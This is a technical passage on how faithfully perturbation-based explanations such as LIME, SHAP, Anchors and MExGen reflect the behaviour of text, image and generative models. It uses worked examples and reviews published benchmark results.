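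For testing faithfulness in general, Lyu and colleagues recommend known-answer tests, tests of whether an explanation helps to predict the model's decisions on new inputs, and checks of basic requirements. They do not include perturbation tests. One of the basic checks replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, after which the explanation should change. A program that always highlights the first five words in alphabetical order would fail this check. Passing it would prove little, because an unfaithful explanation can also change.

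### How much of the score comes from strange inputs

The off-distribution objection to explanations applies equally to these tests, since a model's confidence may drop sharply because a text with half its words missing is unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues estimated the size of the problem by comparing ordinary BERT models with ones also trained on masked inputs. The table gives the average comprehensiveness of LIME's highlights in percentage points. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

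| | SNLI | BoolQ | Evidence Inference | FEVER | MultiRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 82.2 | 52.0 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 39.8 |
| Training with masked inputs | 75.3 | 36.3 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 28.6 |

The score fell on every dataset, by 7 to 16 points. Random search, which tries many random highlights and keeps the one with the best score, had an even larger drop in comprehensiveness on BoolQ, of 24.16 points, from 55.78 to 31.62. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make the measure easier to satisfy because more sets of words will send the model's confidence to an extreme when removed. Sufficiency got worse by 16.92 points on SNLI under random search, but changed little on the other datasets.

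So part of a usual comprehensiveness score probably comes from strange inputs, but the 24-point drop doesn't isolate this effect, because the two sets of models also learned different things. Training on texts with only 5% of their tokens visible encourages a model to learn backup evidence. Removing the highlight then lowers its confidence less, even if the input isn't strange.

The unusual inputs do not fully explain LIME's lead over Integrated Gradients either. On the models trained with masked inputs, the lead shrank by roughly a third to a half, but LIME still led on every dataset, by 8 to 32 points.

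Yin and colleagues, whose work Lyu and colleagues review, try to avoid strange inputs by moving each word's embedding a small distance instead of hiding the word. If a word matters, the output should be more sensitive to this movement. But moving two words the same distance can produce a stranger input for one than for the other. One word may have a hundred neighbours within that distance and another only ten, so moving the second is more likely to produce an embedding unlike that of any real word.

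### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues dealt with the problem for images by retraining the model. In their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), they remove the pixels that an explanation method scores highest from every training and test image, then train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on images with such gaps, a fall in accuracy should come from lost information, and a larger fall counts in favour of the explanation method.

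In their experiments, retrained image classifiers were still reasonably accurate with 90% of the input removed. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the usual fall in accuracy without retraining might come from the unfamiliar gaps. Another possibility is that the remaining pixels contained evidence that the original model ignored and the retrained one learned to use.

The classifier retrained for ROAR may rely on different words from the original, which is a serious problem if the aim is to explain the original model. Suppose a classifier relies only on "superb", and every review in the data that contains "superb" also contains "moving". A faithful method highlights "superb". When the experimenter removes that word from every review and retrains the classifier, it uses "moving" instead and loses no accuracy, so ROAR gives the faithful method a bad score. A method that highlighted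 both words would score better, although the original classifier never used "moving".

ROAR also gives a single result for thousands of explanations. If a method produced a misleading highlight for one rejected loan application and good ones for the other 9,999, the retrained model's accuracy would hardly change. The applicant could learn from ROAR that the method usually highlights useful information, but not whether the highlight for their own application describes the decision. Hase and colleagues give this as a reason for training the model on masked inputs from the start, since the analyst can then test a single highlight on the same model that made the decision.

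### Hiding words at random according to score

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the scores only to choose the top-k list, so a score just above the cutoff counts fully and one just below it doesn't count. In 2023, Zhao and Aletras proposed soft versions of both measures that use all the scores. They scale each score to between 0 and 1 and treat it as a probability. A word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being kept in the sufficiency test and a 90% chance of being hidden in the comprehensiveness test.

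Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted these measures to models that write text. They found that the probability of one particular next word often fell almost to zero when they disturbed the input, which made it a poor measure of how much had changed. They therefore compare the model's probabilities for all possible next words, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Let Δ<sub>kept</sub> be the distance from the original output when high-scoring words tend to stay, Δ<sub>removed</sub> the distance when they tend to go, and Δ<sub>0</sub> the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

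soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ<sub>0</sub> − Δ<sub>kept</sub>) / Δ<sub>0</sub>,

soft comprehensiveness = Δ<sub>removed</sub> / Δ<sub>0</sub>.

Higher is better for both measures, unlike the original sufficiency. If Δ<sub>0</sub> is 0.8, Δ<sub>kept</sub> is 0.2 and Δ<sub>removed</sub> is 0.6, both equal 0.75. Soft comprehensiveness can exceed 1, because a half-hidden text sometimes changes the output more than a blank one.

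Zhao and Shan tested LIME on six language models from the GPT and OPT families. They report the logarithm of the ratio of each score to the score of random attributions, so 0 means no better than random. LIME's soft comprehensiveness was well above random on the three GPT models, averaging between 2.1 and 3.5, but worse than random on the two larger OPT models, averaging about −1.4 and −1.5. Sarpong and Commey observe that evaluations often reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful, even on the same benchmarks.

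### Equalising the amount of text

Soft measures have a flaw that could affect all such comparisons. Suppose a classifier rates an empty text 0.5, and each of ten words adds 0.04, for a total of 0.9. Method A gives every word a score of 0.2 and method B gives every word 0.4, so neither distinguishes between the words. If we use the fall in the rating as the distance, A keeps two words on average and has a soft sufficiency of 0.2, while B keeps four and has 0.4. B also hides twice as many words in the other test, which doubles its soft comprehensiveness, so it does better on both measures only because its word scores are larger.

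Huang and Chan found the same effect with a Llama model on film reviews. On average, random scores kept 80 words of a review, Huang and Chan's own gradient-based method, Grad-ELLM, kept 62, several other gradient methods kept about 20, and Value Zeroing kept 8. The random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM on soft sufficiency.

Their correction raises every score *s*<sub>*i*</sub> to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

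(1/*M*) Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>α</sup> = π.

For scores of 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04 and a target of 0.5, α is 1/2. The new scores are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5, so the test keeps 1.5 of the three words on average. The expected amount of text kept is now the same for every method. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. The correction preserves the order of the words but not the ratios between their scores. In this example, the ratio of the top score to the second falls from about 5 to about 2, so the test no longer measures the method's exact scores.

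They applied the corrected measures to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets, two of which required the models to write text. On soft sufficiency, every method averaged higher than random scores, but none was clearly best. On soft comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM had the highest average for both models, but random scores did better than three of the other seven methods on one model and two on the other.

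Grad-ELLM's first place depends on which datasets are included and how the test is run. On one of the two models, its scores on BoolQ were so much larger than on the other datasets that they dominated the average. Without BoolQ, it would fall from first to fourth, behind Value Zeroing, attention weights and DeepLIFT, another method that uses the model's internals. Huang and Chan also ran a version of the test that keeps the model's attention as it was for the full text, so that hiding a word removes its content without redirecting attention to other words. In this version, Grad-ELLM came seventh on one model and first on the other.

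Zhao and Shan introduced the perturbation method ReAGent along with their measures, and it won 17 of their 18 averaged comparisons. Under the corrected measures, it scored close to random on soft comprehensiveness for both models. The correction may explain part of this reversal, but Huang and Chan also used different models and ran ReAGent for far fewer steps to save computation. They did not test LIME, so its earlier results have no counterpart under the corrected measures.

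Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5, well above the 5% to 20% of a text that a typical highlight contains. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the models need more context than a small selection provides or whether the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. The soft test gives no evidence that short highlights are better than random ones, but it does not rule this out, because it draws words at random instead of keeping exactly the top *k*.

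## Why the k highest scores may not be the best k units

An analyst can measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness for any set of words, even one that no scoring method would select. The analyst can therefore check whether the *k* highest-scoring words do better on these tests than every other set of *k* words, and for some models they always do.

### When top-k selection is right

Suppose the sum that LIME and similar methods fit describes the model exactly, so the output is φ<sub>0</sub> plus a separate effect for each visible unit. Suppose also that the scores equal these effects, as they do for occlusion, Shapley values and a LIME fit to all the units. Let *T* be the sum of all *M* effects and *A* the sum of the effects in the highlight. The full input then gives φ<sub>0</sub> + *T*, the highlight alone gives φ<sub>0</sub> + *A*, and the input without the highlight gives φ<sub>0</sub>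 + *T* − *A*. Subtracting the last two from the first gives

sufficiency = *T* − *A*,

comprehensiveness = *A*.

Sufficiency should be low and comprehensiveness high, so the set with the largest *A* is best on both. If a highlight leaves out a unit with a larger effect than one it contains, swapping the two raises *A*. The best set therefore consists of the *k* units with the largest effects. It also contains the best set of *k* − 1 units, so a single ranking gives the best set of every size.

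The same argument applies to logistic regression, whose output rises whenever the underlying sum rises. It does not apply to ranking by absolute value. In "Brilliant, overlong, warm, witty, tender", the two words with the largest absolute scores are "brilliant" (0.40) and "overlong" (−0.35), which add up to only 0.05, while "brilliant" and "warm" add up to 0.50. If those scores were exact effects, a highlight that includes "overlong" would do badly on both tests, even though it shows readers the main evidence against the verdict.

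### Interactions

In the classifier that rates "not bad overall" 0.8, each word's effect depends on which other words are present. Occlusion, RISE, Shapley values and LIME all rank "not" first, but the classifier rates "not" alone 0.3, which is negative. The positive rating needs both "not" and "bad", so no one-word highlight can reproduce it.

A better scoring method would not ensure that the k highest-scoring words are the best k words. On sufficiency, the best single word was "overall", but the best pair was "not" and "bad". Since that pair excludes "overall", no ranking of the three words can produce the best set for both k = 1 and k = 2.

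### Redundancy

Top-*k* selection also fails when two units supply the same evidence. Suppose a classifier starts at 0.5, adds 0.3 if a review contains "superb" or "excellent" (or both), and adds 0.1 if it contains "funny". A review with all three words scores 0.9. The Shapley values are 0.15 for "superb", 0.15 for "excellent" and 0.10 for "funny", and an equally weighted LIME fit gives the same values. Top-2 selection therefore picks "superb" and "excellent", which together score 0.8, although "superb" and "funny" would score 0.9.

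| Highlight | Rating of the highlight alone | Sufficiency | Rating without the highlight | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb, excellent (top two) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| superb, funny | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| excellent, funny | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Removing the two highest-scoring words lowers the rating more than removing any other pair, but keeping only those two preserves it least. "Excellent" adds nothing when "superb" is visible, so keeping "funny" in its place restores the full rating. No pair is best on both tests, so an analyst has to decide whether the highlighted words should be enough to produce the prediction or should include all the evidence for it.

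The k at which the problem appears depends on the number of synonyms. If four interchangeable words of praise shared the 0.3, each would score 0.075 and "funny" would rank first. The top two would then be "funny" and one word of praise, which is the best choice on both tests. But the top four would be "funny" and three words of praise. Removing them would leave one word of praise in the text and lower the rating by only 0.1, while removing all four words of praise would lower it by 0.3.

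### Searching for the set directly

An analyst can search for the best set without scoring individual units, by testing sets on the model directly. A 40-word text has 91,390 sets of four words and about 77 million sets of eight, so testing them all soon becomes impractical. Hase and colleagues compared several search methods against LIME's top-*k* lists, usually allowing 1,000 model passes per explanation. They used 500 test inputs from each dataset, with the same BERT models and highlight lengths as in their comparison of LIME with Integrated Gradients.

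Besides random search, they tested a method of their own, parallel local search, which works as follows.

1. Start ten separate searches, each from a random set and with a tenth of the budget.
2. In each search, propose a set that has not come up before, usually by swapping one token in the current set for one outside it.
3. Run the model on the new set and move to it only if it scores better.
4. When the budget runs out, return the best set found.

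The table gives the results for ordinary BERT models, in percentage points.

| | SNLI | BoolQ | Evidence Inference | FEVER | MultiRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | | | | | |
| LIME, top *k* | 20.00 | 2.15 | −16.07 | −0.24 | −5.20 |
| Random search | −1.54 | −0.58 | −17.05 | −1.51 | −7.42 |
| Parallel local search | −1.65 | −1.17 | −20.76 | −2.04 | −10.17 |
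| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | | | | | |
| LIME, top *k* | 82.18 | 52.02 | 47.60 | 33.86 | 39.75 |
| Random search | 87.36 | 55.78 | 42.81 | 32.47 | 35.29 |
| Parallel local search | 87.95 | 72.78 | 56.31 | 37.72 | 39.95 |

On SNLI, keeping only LIME's highlight lowered the models' confidence by an average of 20 points compared with the full text, while keeping only the sets from parallel local search raised it slightly. Including the models trained on masked inputs, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, though a few of those wins were tiny, and LIME beat random search on comprehensiveness in 7 of 10. Parallel local search lost to LIME on comprehensiveness only once, on MultiRC with the models trained on masked inputs.

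Random search does well on SNLI partly because the inputs are short. A 24-token input has only 276 sets of two tokens, so 1,000 random tries find nearly all of them. A 300-token document has about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> sets of 15 tokens.

Redundancy may explain why random search does worse on comprehensiveness for long texts. Suppose ten tokens in a 300-token document each provide enough evidence for the label. A random set of 15 tokens contains at least one of them about 41% of the time, which is enough for good sufficiency. Comprehensiveness requires removing all ten, and a random set contains all ten only about twice in a quadrillion tries. LIME can give each of the ten a positive score and so include them all in the highlight.

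Ordered search, another of the search methods, tests top-*k* selection more directly. It uses 250 passes to compute LIME scores and the other 750 to try sets in order of their total score, starting with the top *k*. On SNLI its sufficiency was −1.45. LIME's scores therefore helped locate good sets, but the set with the highest total score was often not a good one.

For short film reviews from SST-2, Hase and colleagues could find the best set by trying every one. A ten-token review has at most 252 sets of any one size, fewer than the number of samples LIME used. The best possible sufficiency was −0.91, compared with 1.98 for LIME, and the best possible comprehensiveness was 56.29, compared with 52.42. LIME's lists were three to four points from the optimum, much closer than on SNLI. Part of this gap may come from errors in the scores rather than from the top-*k* rule.

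Search is less useful when the user wants explanations of several lengths because, unlike LIME, it has to start again for each length. When the researchers divided the 1,000 passes among the four lengths, search did better in 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME in 8. Search also took longer for the same number of passes. For 500 Evidence Inference texts at one length, LIME took 2.5 hours and parallel local search took 5.

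### Does search only exploit the test?

Parallel local search maximises the same quantity the researchers used to evaluate it, so its good results are unsurprising. The usual objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The search might find words that happen to produce a high output in one odd fragment but contribute little to the prediction for the full text.

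Some of the advantage of parallel local search on ordinary models probably came from their erratic behaviour on strange inputs. On models trained on masked inputs, its sufficiency on SNLI worsened from −1.65 to 14.16, and its lead over LIME shrank from 21.7 points to 12.9. Its lead on comprehensiveness for BoolQ shrank from 20.8 points to 11.6. But the two sets of models also learned different things, and more than half of the lead remained in both cases.

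In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) tested the objection more broadly. They used beam search to seek a ranking of all the words in a film review that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every list length. Beam search tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising beginnings, tries every remaining word second after each of these, and continues until the ranking is complete. Each top-*k* list from the ranking therefore contains all the shorter ones, unlike the separate sets that Hase and colleagues found for each length.

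On a RoBERTa sentiment model, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME. It took 4.4 seconds per review, and LIME took 4.8. A version that kept only one partial ranking at each step took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME on the combined measure. A ranking can therefore do better than LIME's on these tests even if the lists must still be nested.

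Zhou and Shah then graded the rankings on two measures the search had not optimised. Removing words in the order found by beam search changed the predicted label after 25.2% of the words on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME. Removing only the top word changed the label in 25.0% of reviews for beam search, 25.5% for LIME and 26.4% for occlusion, which Zhou and Shah prove is the highest possible rate. These results are evidence against narrow overfitting to one formula. However, all three measures test how the same model reacts to deleted words, so a ranking fitted to those reactions could do well on all of them.

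Planted shortcuts are a more independent check. Zhou and Shah planted shortcuts by adding words, adding sentences or replacing words. They then selected as many top-ranked words as they had planted and measured precision, the share of the selected words that were planted. In the "one class" rows, they altered only the texts with a positive label.

| Planted evidence | LIME | SHAP | Beam search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
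| One added word, both classes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| One added word, one class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| An added sentence, both classes | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| An added sentence, one class | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Replaced words, both classes | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Replaced words, one class | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

Beam search beat LIME in one row, lost in two and tied in three. It was clearly ahead on the tests it optimised, but not at finding the words that the model had to use. Zhou and Shah still recommend it, because it performed about as well as the other methods here and better on the tests it optimised. They attribute its best row to the match with the deletion tests. When only one class has an added sentence, deleting that sentence turns the text into an example of the other class, whereas if both classes have one, deletion leaves a text unlike either.

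Another objection is that a sufficient set can leave out inputs the model used. De Cao and colleagues, to whom Hase and colleagues respond, describe a model that reads a sequence of digits and decides whether it contains more 8s than 1s. For the sequence 8, 1, 8, 8, 1, a search for a small sufficient set could return a single 8, since that 8 alone gives the same answer. But the model counted all five digits, and De Cao and colleagues present evidence that a trained model does count them.

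Hase and colleagues reply that the problem is the objective, not the search. If an explanation should contain every digit the model used, the solution is to define "used" precisely and search for digits that meet the definition. This is right, but it also limits what we can conclude from their own results. The SNLI figures are good evidence that LIME's top *k* can be far from the best set for sufficiency, but not that the model relied on the words found by search when given the whole text.

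### Minimal sufficient subsets and Anchors

Searching for a minimal sufficient subset also removes the need to choose *k*. A subset of units is sufficient if the model's label stays the same when all other units are hidden, and minimal if removing any unit from it would change the label. For "not bad overall", with ratings above 0.5 counted as positive, the only minimal sufficient subset is "not" and "bad", so the highlight includes both interacting words.

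Hiding everything else is an extreme test, though. For example, a classifier might label a text positive if it contains "superb", except when "dull" appears without "never". For the text "superb, never dull", the word "superb" alone is a minimal sufficient subset. But the classifier labels "superb" and "dull" together negative, so "superb" doesn't guarantee the positive label in other fragments of the same text.

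Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, checks for this by looking for the smallest set of words that keeps the label in at least 95% of random fragments. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) describes the default version for text, in which each word outside the candidate set has a 50% chance of being replaced by the token "UNK". The set's precision is the share of these fragments that keep the original label.

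For "superb, never dull", the precision of "superb" is 0.75, because a quarter of the fragments contain "dull" but not "never". "Superb" and "never" together have a precision of 1, so Anchors would return that pair. In Lopardo and colleagues' example, a restaurant review praises the food and calls the service "not bad", and the anchor is "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97. The anchor's coverage, the share of reviews in the collection that contain all four words, is 12%.

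Trying every set is again too slow for long texts, so the software uses an approximate search. Lopardo and colleagues analysed an exhaustive version and proved that its anchors never include words the classifier ignores. For linear classifiers on TF-IDF values, the exhaustive version picks the words with the largest coefficients, after multiplying each coefficient by a factor that is higher for rarer words. This agrees with the additive case, where ranking the units is enough to find the best set.

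However, Anchors can miss a repeated word because it hides each occurrence separately. Suppose a classifier requires both "good" and "service", and "good" occurs five times in the review. All five copies disappear in only one fragment in 32, so "service" alone has a precision of 0.97 and passes the 95% threshold. The anchor would therefore omit "good". LIME avoids this problem because it hides all copies of a word together.

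An anchor also preserves only the label, not the confidence. In the review with "superb", "excellent" and "funny", any one of the three words keeps the rating above 0.5, so each is an anchor with a precision of 1. The exhaustive version breaks such ties at random. A reader who sees only "funny" would not learn that the review contains two stronger words, or that other anchors exist.

In the experiments of Hase and colleagues, Anchors had lower comprehensiveness than LIME on all five datasets for ordinary models and better sufficiency only on SNLI. Anchors is designed to find words that keep the label the same when much of the remaining text is still visible, which these tests don't measure. Its search also took more than three times as long as Hase and colleagues' own search for the same number of model passes.

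### Optimised masks for images

For an image, an analyst can treat the mask itself as a set of adjustable numbers. Each pixel or region gets a value *m*<sub>*i*</sub> between 0, fully hidden, and 1, fully visible. The search for a sufficient region of fixed area is then

maximise *f*(*h*(*m*)), with the average of the *m*<sub>*i*</sub> equal to *a*,

where *a* might be 0.1 for a tenth of the picture. Minimising the output on the complementary mask, 1 − *m*, would instead look for a region whose removal matters. The area plays the role of *k*, and the search judges all the visible regions together, so it can keep two regions that matter only in combination.

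Fong and Vedaldi search for a mask by gradient descent, repeatedly changing it a little in the direction that improves the objective. This requires the model's gradients, so it doesn't work on a model that returns only outputs.

A mask with intermediate values may also have no equivalent highlight. Suppose a network recognises a guitar neck only when all four of its patches are at least half visible, and the area limit allows two full patches. The mask can set all four to 0.5 and keep the label. A highlight must show or hide each patch completely, so it can show only two of the four and loses the label.

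For this reason, Hase and colleagues adapted the idea to text with masks that fully keep or hide each token. Their gradient search adjusts the probability of keeping each token, with a penalty that pulls the share of tokens kept towards 5%. It did worse than random search on both measures on all five datasets. Gradients may be a better guide in images, where neighbouring pixels tend to carry similar information.

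### Hard and soft stability

The highest-scoring units can be enough to produce the model's label, but revealing a little more of the input can still change it. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example with a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. The network labels a photograph "goldfish", and it gives the same label when shown only the quarter of the picture with the highest SHAP scores. Adding one more patch changes the label to "axolotl".

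A highlight is hard stable with radius *r* if adding any *r* or fewer units leaves its label unchanged. Checking this takes many model runs. If a picture has 196 patches and the highlight contains 49, there are 10,879 ways to add at most two of the other patches and more than 500 million ways to add at most five.

Xue and colleagues avoid checking them all by replacing the model with a smoothed one. The smoothed model averages the original's outputs over random masks that keep each visible unit with probability λ. An added unit affects only the share λ of masks that keep it, so it can change a class probability by at most λ. In the worst case, each addition lowers the leading class by λ and raises the runner-up by λ. The label is therefore safe for

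*r* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>) / (2λ)

additions, where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes, rounding down if *r* is not a whole number. With probabilities of 0.75 and 0.20 and λ = 1/8, *r* is 2.2, which guarantees two additions. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, which makes its predictions from fragments with seven-eighths of the units hidden and is less accurate as a result.

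*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less strict property, soft stability, that an analyst can measure on the original model. The stability rate at radius *r* is the share of all possible additions of up to *r* units that leave the highlight's label unchanged. For the highlight "superb" in "superb, never dull", an analyst can add nothing, "never" or "dull" at radius 1. Only "dull" changes the label, so the rate is 2/3 and the highlight is not hard stable at radius 1. At radius 2, the analyst can also add both words, which keeps the label, so the rate rises to 3/4.

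This last figure equals the Anchors precision of "superb" because, at the largest possible radius, drawing an addition at random amounts to flipping a coin for every hidden unit, which is how Anchors samples. The two measures then differ only if the highlight alone gets a different label from the full input.

To estimate the rate, Jin and colleagues draw *N* random additions and count how many keep the label. The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

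*N* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε<sup>2</sup>).

With ε and δ both 0.1, this takes 150 model runs, however many patches the picture has. They also use sampling to certify hard stability. If 22 random additions all keep the label, an analyst can be 90% confident that at most 10% of additions would change it. This guarantee is weaker than true hard stability, which allows no exceptions.

Jin and colleagues tested LIME on a Vision Transformer with 2,000 photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and highlighted the top 25% of patches. For a picture of a loggerhead turtle, the model gave the correct label from the highlighted patches, but adding three more changed the label to "coral reef". Across the photographs, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient methods, and every method did better than random highlights. The methods differed less on a RoBERTa model with 10,653 tweets. The researchers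 used only square patches and a fixed 25% cutoff, and they note that the results depend on such choices.

The cutoff matters even for an additive model, where the top *k* is provably the best set on the other two tests. Suppose a classifier starts at 0.5, adds 0.2 for "brilliant" and 0.1 for "warm", and subtracts 0.25 for "overlong". It rates a review with all three words 0.55, which is positive. "Brilliant" is the best one-word highlight, with a rating of 0.7, but adding "overlong" lowers the rating to 0.45, which is negative. "Brilliant" and "warm" together keep the rating positive whether or not "overlong" is visible.

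Xue and colleagues use this idea to choose the length of a highlight. They add units in order of their scores until the highlight keeps the original label, the highlight is stable under a chosen number of additions, and removing a chosen number of other units from the full input doesn't change the label. On their smoothed models, SHAP's ranking tended to need fewer units than the others and plain gradients more, but the differences were often small. In the three-word review, requiring stability under one addition would stop the procedure at two words. The procedure always ends, because nothing can be added to a highlight of the whole input, but a highlight that long doesn't explain the label.

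## Perturbation-based explanations of text written by language models

A language model that summarises an article or answers a question writes text, so there is no class label to preserve or class probability to explain. The analyst must first choose a numerical measure of how much the output changes when part of the input is removed. Computing time is also a bigger problem than with a classifier, because the input may be a whole news article and each perturbed version needs another run of a large model.

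### Turning an answer into a number

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compare six candidates for this number. One requires the model's probabilities. It is the average log-probability of the original answer,

*S* = (1/ℓ) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ln *p*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, perturbed input),

where *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>ℓ</sub> are the tokens of that answer. The model writes nothing new. The analyst feeds it the perturbed input and looks up the probability of each original token, given the tokens before it.

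Suppose a model answers "born in Houston" and gives the three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Removing the sentence that names the city lowers the last probability to 0.05. *S* falls from −0.14 to −1.07, so the sentence scores 0.92. If the same three words were part of a 30-word answer and removing the sentence didn't affect the other 27 probabilities, the sentence would score only 0.09. A sentence that supplies one fact in a long summary can therefore rank low even if that fact depends on it entirely.

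Many commercial services return only text, so the model has to write a new answer to each perturbed input, and the analyst measures how similar that answer is to the original. One measure is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two answers. Another is BERTScore, which uses token embeddings to match the tokens of the two answers.

Similarity can drop because of wording that does not matter. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a model writes that Beyoncé "was born and raised in Houston". Removing "and raised" from the context changes the output to "was born in Houston" and lowers the similarity from 1.0 to 0.4, although the answer is just as correct. Similarity can also miss a real effect. If hiding a sentence lowers the probability of "Houston" from 0.9 to 0.6, a model that always writes the most probable word still writes "Houston", so the sentence scores zero.

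The choice of measure affects the ranking a good deal. For news summaries by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, the rank correlation between scores based on log-probability and scores based on similarity was between 0.43 and 0.58. The five text-only measures agreed better with one another, at 0.68 to 0.95. Explanations usually did best when the researchers tested them with the same measure that had produced them. Log-probability also did well on the other tests, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend it where it is available. Among the text-only measures, BERTScore came closest to log-probability.

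### Sentences first, then words

Their method, MExGen, saves runs by starting with large units and splitting only some of them.

1. Divide the context into sentences, or into paragraphs or documents if it is very long. Exclude parts that need no explanation, such as punctuation, the system prompt and, for question answering, the question itself.
2. Score each unit by dropping units from the text and recording the chosen number.
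3. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1. Select the units that are among the *k* highest and also reach a threshold.
4. Split the selected units into phrases or words, and leave the others whole.
5. Score this mixture of large and small units in the same way.

If four sentences score 0.60, 0.45, 0.10 and 0, their rescaled scores are 1, 0.5, −0.67 and −1. For DistilBART, the researchers mostly used *k* = 3 and a threshold of 1/3, so they would split the first two sentences in this example. For larger models, they split the top quarter of the sentences, without a threshold. For questions about a short paragraph, they split only the top sentence.

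Scoring sentences first, then splitting only the highest-scoring ones into words, can take far fewer model runs than scoring every word. For an article with 40 sentences of 20 words each, at ten runs per unit, scoring all 800 words would take 8,000 runs. Scoring the 40 sentences takes 400 runs. Splitting the three highest-scoring sentences leaves 37 sentences and 60 words to score, which takes another 970 runs, for a total of 1,370.

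For steps 2 and 5, MExGen can use leave-one-out, a local version of Shapley values that hides only neighbouring units, or a modified LIME called C-LIME. C-LIME draws five to ten masks per unit, while LIME draws thousands regardless of the text's length. C-LIME also never hides more than two or three units at once. LIME's text version hides half of the units on average, and a model given half of an article may summarise a different story. C-LIME's inputs all stay close to the original, so LIME's proximity weights would make little difference. C-LIME instead gives the same total weight to the masks that hide one unit, those that hide two, and those that hide three.

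### What the first cut can miss

In earlier methods, *k* only determined what the reader saw, but in MExGen it also determines which sentences are scored word by word. If a sentence is not in the top *k* in the first round, its words never get their own scores, even if the second round uses more masks.

A sentence may not be selected even if some of its words matter. One phrase may make the original answer more likely and another less likely, so hiding the whole sentence changes little. Two sentences that repeat the same fact may also both go unselected, because leave-one-out scores redundant units near zero, and MExGen uses only leave-one-out in the first round for the larger models. C-LIME can hide both sentences together but will rarely do so, because a mask that hides three of 40 sentences at random includes a given pair once in 260 draws on average.

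The threshold does not prevent the wrong sentences from being split, because rescaling always sets the highest score to 1, even if all the scores are tiny and differ only through noise. Users can select the sentences by hand, which helps if they already suspect a particular passage.

### How well MExGen did

The researchers tested the rankings with deletion curves, removing up to 20% of the tokens. The curves show how far the output moves from the original answer, so a larger area under the curve means a better ranking. XSUM and CNN/DM are sets of news articles to summarise, and SQuAD consists of questions about short passages. The areas are comparable only within a row, because the models and measures differ between rows.

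| Dataset and model | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Partition SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSUM, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM, Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/DM, Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen beat Partition SHAP on seven of the eight dataset-model combinations the researchers tried, although Partition SHAP had at least as many model runs. Leave-one-out inside MExGen was nearly as good as C-LIME, so most of MExGen's advantage probably comes from the choice of units and the two rounds, and little from the changes to LIME. The researchers also compared C-LIME more directly with ordinary LIME, using the same units and the same number of runs. C-LIME was clearly better, but they could run this comparison only for DistilBART on XSUM.

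Like other removal tests, this one resembles the explanation method it evaluates. The researchers got better evidence by using different measures for the explanations and the test. They explained DistilBART's summaries with BERTScore and tested the explanations with log-probability, and C-LIME still outperformed Partition SHAP.

In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought explanations based on BERTScore better showed how the model had written a summary, and 35% preferred those based on log-probability. These answers are evidence of how plausible the explanations seemed to practitioners, not of how faithfully they reflected the model's behavior.

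### One linear model over the sentences

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also adapts LIME to generated text. According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, it divides the context into units such as sentences, works at a single level of detail that the user sets in advance, and requires the model's probabilities. Because it uses only one level, it does not discard any sentences early, but it cannot highlight anything smaller than the units it started with.

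Like any additive surrogate, it also cannot show that two sentences, such as "Anna's sister lives in the capital" and "The capital is Oslo", matter only together.

### A surrogate trained in advance

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* proposes ESCI, which moves the model runs to a training phase. The first of ESCI's two parts is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number called the energy, which should be low if the two belong together. The researchers train this network on the language model's own responses, with mismatched pairs and responses from other writers as counterexamples.

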